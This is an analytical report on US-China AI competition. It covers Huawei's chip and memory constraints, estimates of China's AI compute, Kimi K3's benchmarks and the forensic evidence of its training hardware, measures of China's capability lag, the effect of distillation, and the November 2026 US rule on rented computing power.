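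Only the 950DTs with Chinese memory indicate how much Huawei could produce using domestic high-bandwidth memory alone, and they amount to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. Adding the 950PRs brings the share to roughly 2%. Epoch AI expects production with Chinese high-bandwidth memory to grow about eightfold by 2028, to around a million H100-equivalents, but by then Nvidia would be producing nearly 100 million a year.

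Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's output in 2030 is much less certain. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, more than half of what Nvidia is producing in 2026. That would be a small share of the world's supply but enough to equip several large developers.

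### Would H200s displace Huawei's chips?

These figures weaken the argument that H200 sales slow Huawei down. Liang's remarks to DeepSeek's investors suggest that Huawei cannot meet existing demand. If Tencent bought H200s instead of Ascends, Huawei would sell the Ascends to another buyer, so for now American chips mostly add to China's supply.

The 879,000 H200s approved for sale to China would add the equivalent of at least 879,000 H100s to the country's supply, about as much computing power as Huawei's entire estimated output in 2026. Each H200 also has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which American companies may not sell to China separately. Together, the approved chips contain more than five times as much of this memory as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese manufacturers in 2026.

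The better argument for sales is that they could slow the improvement of Huawei's software. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, owes much of its quality to AI developers who push the chips to their limits and expose faults, which Nvidia then fixes. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. A shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese developers a reason to keep trying to use Huawei's, and Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips and software faster than their specifications suggest.

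Selling H200s would weaken that incentive, but probably not by much. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, and Huawei still made an estimated 800,000 Ascend chips that year. Beijing can also protect Huawei by limiting imports whenever Nvidia's chips threaten its sales. American sales could begin to take customers from Huawei once it had enough memory to meet demand, but that is also when Beijing would be most likely to limit imports. Sales are therefore least likely to hurt Huawei now, when the chips are most valuable to China.

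Sacks and McGuire also draw opposite conclusions from the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The restrictions have largely worked, so each H200 is worth more to a Chinese buyer, and Washington gives up more by approving its sale. If the restrictions had failed, Huawei could supply China anyway, and refusing to sell H200s would mainly cost Nvidia revenue.

### How much compute China has

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published a central estimate that Chinese companies had access to AI chips equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, about an eighth of the world's supply, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate was meant to include all chips available to these companies, wherever the chips were and however the companies had obtained them.

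| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Estimates from Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | A published estimate for 2024, a simulation for 2025 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and estimates of shipments |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | A simulation based on known data centres |

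Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the Chinese-made total, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and others account for the rest. Each unknown in the simulations, such as the number of chips in a data centre, has a range of plausible values. The simulations draw from these ranges many thousands of times and add up the results. A single news story can shift the estimates considerably. The charges over the alleged Super Micro scheme alone raised the median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

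A second ChinaTalk article, prepared separately, instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. It also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement provides only limited support for the figure, because the second estimate depends on ChinaTalk's assumption of 20% chip utilization. The same demand would require 1.9 million H100-equivalents at 30% utilization and 5.6 million at 10%.

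Smuggling may be larger than ChinaTalk supposed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is fairly firm, since indictments and investigative reporting alone point to almost 300,000. Trade statistics may also point to smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such records often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

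Public data do not show how many chips Chinese companies rent, and even an upper limit is hard to establish. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those that went to China, to companies that don't rent them out and to American frontier developers. That leaves about 9 million that anyone might rent, and Chinese companies certainly use only some of them.

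Later estimates of China's total compute are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that China had 4.6 million H100-equivalents and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. About 65% of the 2027 total would be American-designed. In its newer model, ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, with some 1.2 million H100-equivalents in large clusters alone. These figures imply a total of around 6 million.

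New chips explain only part of the increase. The Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk both put rented compute at about a million, so nearly all of the difference between their estimates is in chips inside China, which the Institute puts at 3.6 million and ChinaTalk put at 1.8 million in April. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would account for less than half of that difference, and H200 deliveries for almost none of it. Unless smugglers or other Chinese chipmakers supplied far more than earlier estimates allowed for, the two estimates differ on how many chips China already had.

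A Chinese industry forecast is closer to the lower count. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast that China's "intelligent computing power" would reach 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026 as AI demand surges*. An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second. The total equals 2.6 million H100s if these are 16-bit operations, or 1.3 million if they are 8-bit. The forecast probably leaves out many smuggled chips, because Chinese companies have good reason not to report them.

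The size of the American lead depends just as much on what one counts. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Sixteen times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be 74 million, but the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and Nvidia's output for 2026 total only 43 million. ServerNews describes the same ratio as the American advantage in compute for training, a narrower measure that could be consistent with these totals.

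ChinaTalk's 90% range is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than three times the number of H200-class chips that BIS approved. Even if Nvidia and AMD had delivered all of those chips, the total would have been well inside the range.

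## Kimi K3 and the measurement of China's lag

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. A week earlier SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Estimates of how far China's best models trail mostly fall between four and nine months. Researchers disagree more about the cause, particularly how much Chinese developers owe to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models.

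### What Moonshot released

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's V3, but about four times as large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Moonshot AI estimated in its release announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that changes to the architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as its predecessor, K2.

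Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Its results put K3 mostly between those two and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model:

| Test | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2, professional work (Elo rating) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 | 1,600 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
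| SWE Marathon, long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| HLE-Full, expert-level questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one competitor beats the other. Fable 5's 92-point lead over K3 on professional work means judges should prefer its output about 63% of the time.

Some of Moonshot's choices may have made K3 look stronger against its rivals. It ran K3 in its own coding software for most of the programming tests, although K3 scored almost the same on DeepSWE with other software. When Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy, Opus 4.8 answered instead, which may have lowered some of Fable 5's scores. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, called K3's scores exceptionally strong but found the model somewhat brittle.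 Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI after working in the White House, thought K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 in coding sessions, which would put it about four to six months behind.

DeepSeek's R1 had caused alarm largely because it was so cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts it with K3, which was not cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Ball noted that K3 uses a lot of tokens, so its price per token makes it look cheaper than it is.

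Two days after the release, Moonshot suspended subscriptions because it lacked the chips to serve more users. K3 is hard to serve even for a company with plenty of chips, because its parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes and Moonshot recommends running it on systems of 64 or more chips. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that a small, skilled laboratory can reduce the compute it needs to make a frontier model even if it lacks the resources to serve one. Moonshot made K3 open-weight and promised to release the parameters within days. DeepSeek, which was in a similar position after R1, had also made its model open-weight.

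### Which chips trained K3

The White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had illicitly obtained from American developers, as McGuire recounted in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot and the Chinese embassy denied the allegations.

According to the White House's account, as reported by the Institute for Progress (IFP), the "banned" chips were Nvidia GB300s that Moonshot accessed through cloud services. Chinese companies could generally still rent such chips abroad at the time, so Moonshot may not have broken any American export rule if its cloud provider had imported them lawfully.

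In November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published technical evidence that six models four Chinese companies had released since April contained traces of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips (Mahadik, 2026, *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*). The models include K3, its successor K3.1 Pro and both versions of DeepSeek's V4.

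DePue's method relies on how developers prepare a model for training. Software first fills the model with random-looking numbers, which an algorithm generates from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, but a chip divides this work among its processor cores, so where each number ends up depends on how many cores the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 cores for Hopper chips such as the H100, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

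Each core runs 2,048 threads, or parallel streams of work. If every thread fills one position per pass, a Hopper chip fills 270,336 positions in its first pass and a GB300 fills 311,296. After position 270,336, the two chips put different numbers in the same places. Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few nearly intact, and DePue searched for the seed and core count that would reproduce those few.

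DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). For the smaller version of V4, a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 failed to reproduce them. For K3, a rented GB200 system closely reproduced 13 surviving rows. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reported that DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time.

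This is strong evidence that Moonshot used Blackwell chips, and K3's core count fits the White House's claim about GB300s. The evidence cannot establish whether the chips were in Thailand, who owned them or whether Moonshot had any right to use them. The trace dates from before training, so Moonshot could have prepared the model on one kind of chip and trained it on another, though it would have had little reason to. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had checked his results. By mid-November no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

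DePue estimated that K3 and the larger V4 each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. He put the cost of some of these clusters at $200–300 million, at about $70,000 per chip, which implies 2,900 to 4,300 chips. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so if the chips were GB300s, such a cluster had the computing power of about 7,000 to 11,000 H100s, or roughly 3.5 to 5 times that of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. That is less than 1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but K3 is not a good example of a Chinese developer managing without advanced American chips.

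However, Blackwell chips do not seem to have been essential. The newest Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent models that DePue examined show the Hopper pattern, and the food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model entirely on its own specialised chips.

### Measuring the lag

A capability lag is the time between one country reaching a level of performance and another reaching it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 defines the gap in much the same way. Analysts can apply this definition looking backward or forward.

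Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January and 150 in July, when a Chinese model first reaches 140. The backward-looking lag in July is six months. The forward-looking lag is the time Chinese developers will take to reach 150, which is not yet known. A sudden American advance does not immediately change the backward-looking lag, even if China will need a year to match the advance. In August, IFP made a forward-looking prediction that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

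The backward-looking lag also grows by a month every month until the next strong Chinese release, then drops. An estimate made in the week of K3's release therefore measures the lag near a low point.

Several organisations measure capability, and each one tests something different.

**Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).** Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. The statistical model behind it gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finds the capability that best explains a model's scores:

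expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This method lets Epoch AI compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

In a comparison that predates K3, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison from May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. More recently, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

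*Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a November paper on how models reason, lists K3's score as 157.4, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 155.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 155.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released seven months before K3, scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's earlier data, so K3's lag was probably less than seven months at release. But the uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 Pro, 148.8 to 157.2, is as wide as the 8-point gap between open and closed models. The index is more useful for tracking a trend over several years than for ranking two recent models.

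**Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.** This index also combines many benchmarks. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that two months earlier, the best open-weight model had trailed the closed leader by three points.

The measured gap grew sixfold in two months partly because American developers released stronger models and partly because Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests. Chinese models did worse on some of the new tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Converting the 18-point gap into months would require knowing how older American models score on the new tests. Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag could reach nine months.

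**Human preferences.** On the website Arena, users compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Within hours of its release, K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding ranking, NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the American lead on Arena's main ranking shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

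These percentages are less informative than they seem. Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing how often voters are predicted to prefer one model to another. If the top American model had a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer that model to the top Chinese one about 56% of the time. Many requests are also too easy to show a difference between two strong models.

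**Task length.** METR, a research nonprofit, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Mozilla, which advocates open models, used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months in September. It also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. The Artificial Analysis results from November suggest the opposite trend, so extrapolating from these growth rates would be unwise.

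**Government evaluations.** A week after K3's release, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports their tests of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

| Test | K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score for exploiting known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 32% | 76% | 24% |
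| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chooses, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

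McGuire took the assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that UK AISI had earlier put the gap for open-weight models at four to seven months. That was down from the six to ten months UK AISI had measured in 2025, but the institute warned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent American advances. The joint assessment lends some support to that caution, although K3's overall cyber rating is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

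K3 could therefore lead a coding ranking and fail all of the hardest hacking tasks in the same month. Some figures also compare different groups. Mozilla compared open models with closed ones, and some open models are American. Most analysts date models by their public release, but American developers often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Six to seven months is a reasonable estimate for publicly released models across a broad range of tests, but the lag in any particular skill may be much shorter or longer.

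### What distillation does

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is often legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, for example, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), and OpenAI sells tools for distillation. The dispute is over large-scale distillation of a competitor's model without permission, which American companies call adversarial distillation.

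Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves compute because models otherwise learn hard skills mainly by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts has to generate about a thousand answers to find one worth learning from. A stronger model can supply a good answer straight away. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A developer that distils can avoid part of that computation.

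In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, and DeepSeek and Moonshot together for about 3 million. In September Anthropic reported over 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, most of them from Alibaba. Fudan University (2026) noted that Anthropic's February announcement also argued for export controls on chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both the accusations and the controls, but only it can see who has been using its models.

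The number of exchanges does not show how much a developer gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the campaigns Anthropic described in February had a very mixed effect, since developers use most distillation for routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and improving their detection of copying campaigns. Anthropic now also charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer. It said early evidence showed that copiers were collecting 90–99% less data, though it does not expect this effect to last. It also said the measures might cost it 5–7% of its revenue. Hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less well, because a customer still receives the finished code and can test whether it works.

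### From a 16-fold advantage to a 6.5-month lead

In an analysis summarised by ChinaTalk, IFP tries to measure how much distillation has narrowed the American lead. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the latter rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about 6.5 months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

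Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so if each doubling counts equally, it is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A lead of 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings, or a fourfold advantage. Chinese developers therefore perform as if they had four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours describes the effect of distillation.

The value of a doubling depends on how fast the frontier moves. If one doubling is worth 3.25 months, the frontier advances as though compute were growing about 13-fold a year, counting both additional chips and better methods. OpenAI's compute has been growing roughly fourfold a year, so better methods would have to contribute a factor of a little over three. The estimates of that factor from Mertens and colleagues and from Amodei give different leads:

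| Yearly gain from better methods | Combined yearly growth | Value of one doubling | Lead from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (Mertens and colleagues, shared methods) | 9-fold | 3.7 months | 15 months |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 16-fold | 3.0 months | 12 months |
| 7-fold (Mertens and colleagues, one modest score) | 28-fold | 2.5 months | 10 months |

IFP's 13 months is within this range, but the part left for distillation to explain varies from 3.5 to 8.5 months. Even this range may be too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress can change nearly tenfold when some of their assumptions are changed. It also suggests that some improvements work better at larger scales. If so, developers with less compute would benefit less from them, and the expected lead would be longer.

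The ratio of 16 is uncertain too. IFP's own August 2026 report put the American advantage at about 10 times and the lead at about eight months, and cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to that lead. At 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage is worth 10.8 months, which is less than three months longer than the reported lead and so leaves less than three months to attribute to distillation. The two sets of figures agree on the effect of distillation only if a doubling is worth much more time in one than in the other.

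It is also unclear whether to compare the compute of whole countries or of single developers, since a country's best model comes from one developer. DeepSeek's 20,000 H-series equivalents are about one eighty-fifth of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, which the formula converts to a lag of 21 months. Liang's own estimate in July was 12 to 18 months, and DeepSeek claimed a lag of three to six months in reasoning in its V4 paper.

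IFP used experimental evidence, including DeepSeek's attempts to distil R1 into smaller models, rather than simply assuming that distillation accounts for the whole difference. In one attempt, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The gain is large, but DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model's reasoning, and the small model started far below the frontier. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer gains when its own model is already nearly as good as the one it copies.

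Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimated that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, a proportional increase close to IFP's result. Distillation seems likely to shorten Chinese developers' lag by some months, but the evidence does not establish whether by three or seven.

### What else could explain K3

Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that examples from frontier models are a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise points to original work that Chinese developers have published and American researchers recognise.

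Bakker's view is compatible with IFP's estimate. On IFP's figures, Chinese developers would be 13 months behind without any distillation. They could still build models that nobody had two years ago, which would take skilled researchers and thousands of chips. Beren disagrees with IFP more directly, because Beren does not expect Chinese progress to slow much if American companies cut off access.

Followers can also learn from leaders without copying their outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers change jobs, exchange gossip and reconstruct methods from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. According to ChinaTalk, specialised training data and practice tasks also become much cheaper within months of American developers buying them.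 ChinaTalk calls all these advantages "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy, and expects them to be worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months.

K3's weak results in the hacking tests may be a sign of distillation. The public versions of American models have safeguards that limit help with cyberattacks, so a developer that trained a model on their answers would have few good examples of advanced hacking. But the best American models may simply have had more training in this area, and the tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

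Copying is also less useful for overtaking a leader than for catching up, which matters more as the gap narrows. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press account cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that distillation could keep narrowing the gap with Claude but would hardly let ByteDance overtake it. The Information instead attributed the ban to ByteDance's wish to avoid angering the White House.

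The new defences should provide a better test than any of these estimates. If distillation shortens the lag by six months and Anthropic and OpenAI can block most of it, the lag should grow noticeably during 2027. If Beren is right, the lag should hardly change. But the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips within weeks of the new defences, so a longer lag would not by itself show which measure caused it.

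## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

The restriction on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS issued it. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 H100s. Data centres already above that limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what its developers can use to train frontier models. How much of this compute Chinese developers lose will depend on enforcement, and BIS may lack the legal authority for part of the rule.

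### How Chinese companies came to rent restricted chips

In January 2009, long before the first AI chip rules, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who rents a computer sends it data and gets results back, but the machine stays where it is, so BIS saw no export.

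By October 2023 BIS was concerned that China would use rented computing to undermine the 2022 chip rule. According to Mondaq, it wrote that it was still considering how to respond. BIS responded in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 by presuming that certain cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an unauthorised export of the advanced models the rule controlled. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, renting remained legal.

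Southeast Asian companies built data centres to meet the demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026). In the years after the controls began, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22%, according to JPMorgan figures in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, although a billing address does not show where the chips went.

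Mint puts investment in data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours at more than $30 billion, much of it to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Malaysia is friendly with Beijing, has a large Chinese-speaking population and welcomes data centres. The Singaporean cloud company Aolani, for example, held about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026, and its major Chinese customer was ByteDance. ByteDance would have needed a licence to buy restricted chips for its own site in the region, but it could rent them from Aolani.

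ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Capacity in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ChinaTalk partly inferred who the tenants are, and the data may omit smaller sites.

The Chinese government was blocking H200 imports at the border to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. This gave Chinese companies another reason to rent computing power abroad. A developer in Beijing could have US permission to buy H200s and still find it easier to use newer chips in Malaysia.

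### Megaspeed, Super Micro and the limits of inspection

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling 22%, according to Mint. The same intermediaries can do both, because a company that buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia can rent them to Chinese customers or send them to China.

The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of one such intermediary, Megaspeed. ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. At the ratio of power to chips in Humain's plans, that would power about 22,000 current Nvidia chips. The investigation does not prove that Megaspeed broke the law, but the reported purchases show how much hardware a little-known company could acquire.

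The Super Micro prosecution concerns the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion of technology. Moolenaar argued for new tracking requirements in March 2026, citing charges brought that month against three people over billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

American officials check for smuggling by visiting the places where the chips are supposed to be, but such visits can fail. Mint describes an indictment over a visit to a Southeast Asian warehouse in December 2025. A company allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China, then showed the American officer dummy servers labeled with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is continuing.

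Only eight export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, and one in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department expects to have 20 worldwide by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand, and could have 65 a year later if Congress funds them. More visits would help against smuggling, but officers who confirm that chips are where they should be still can't tell who is using them remotely from China.

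### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The rule deals with this by making suppliers find out who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from China and the other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s or just over 200 B300s. This is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer in most countries import each year without a licence.

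DeepSeek could still have trained V3 under the threshold. On 758 H100s, the 2.8 million chip-hours it reported would have taken about five months instead of two. But the clusters that DePue inferred for K3 and the larger V4 had roughly 9 to 15 times as much computing power as those 758 chips. The threshold also affects serving. Two hundred B300s are enough for only three of the 64-chip systems that Moonshot recommends for running K3, which is far too few for a popular chatbot.

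Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Holland & Knight explains that BIS adds up the capacity of data centres connected to work as a single pool. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and use them for small experiments, though hardly for a frontier training run.

### Ownership and the customer's customers

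The rule applies the same test to customers renting computing power as to chip buyers, based on where a company has its headquarters or ultimate parent. Suppliers have to ask whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control a data centre's customers. BIS says this is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

A chip supplier therefore has to know who its customer's customers are. It must collect evidence of the checks that the data centre carries out and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so without the presumption a supplier might benefit from asking few questions.

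The rule also covers access through intermediaries. Suppose a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners rents a large cluster, trains a model on it and gives the model to a company in Shanghai. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), BIS requires a licence for this.

If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after passing the checks at delivery, the operator itself needs permission, even though the chips have not moved. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain it, and BIS confirmed the February deadline in guidance of 1 December, according to VOA. BIS will decide case by case and expects about a hundred more applications a year. It has not said what would count in an applicant's favour, but Southeast Asian operators with Chinese clients expect licences to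 be hard to get.

### Five countries and the chip factories

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. This requirement applies whoever rents the chips. BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates. Suppliers do not need this licence for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if they file monthly reports identifying the parties, products and quantities. The rental limit has no exemption for American companies, so an American operator in Malaysia that imports chips without a licence still needs permission to rent them to Tencent.

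BIS also tightened its rules for foundries, which make chips for other companies. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes two ways of showing this for designers from China and several other groups of countries, including the five above, according to a second National Law Review article. These designers now generally need approved or authorised status. Huawei's use of a shell company to get processor dies from TSMC shows why BIS wants such checks.

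The foundry rules also affect products that have little to do with frontier AI. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. It expects BIS to approve most of the phone chips eventually, but BIS now processes licences much more slowly. Israeli chip designers that do not already have approved status also face disruption, because companies based in Israel cannot qualify for authorised status instead.

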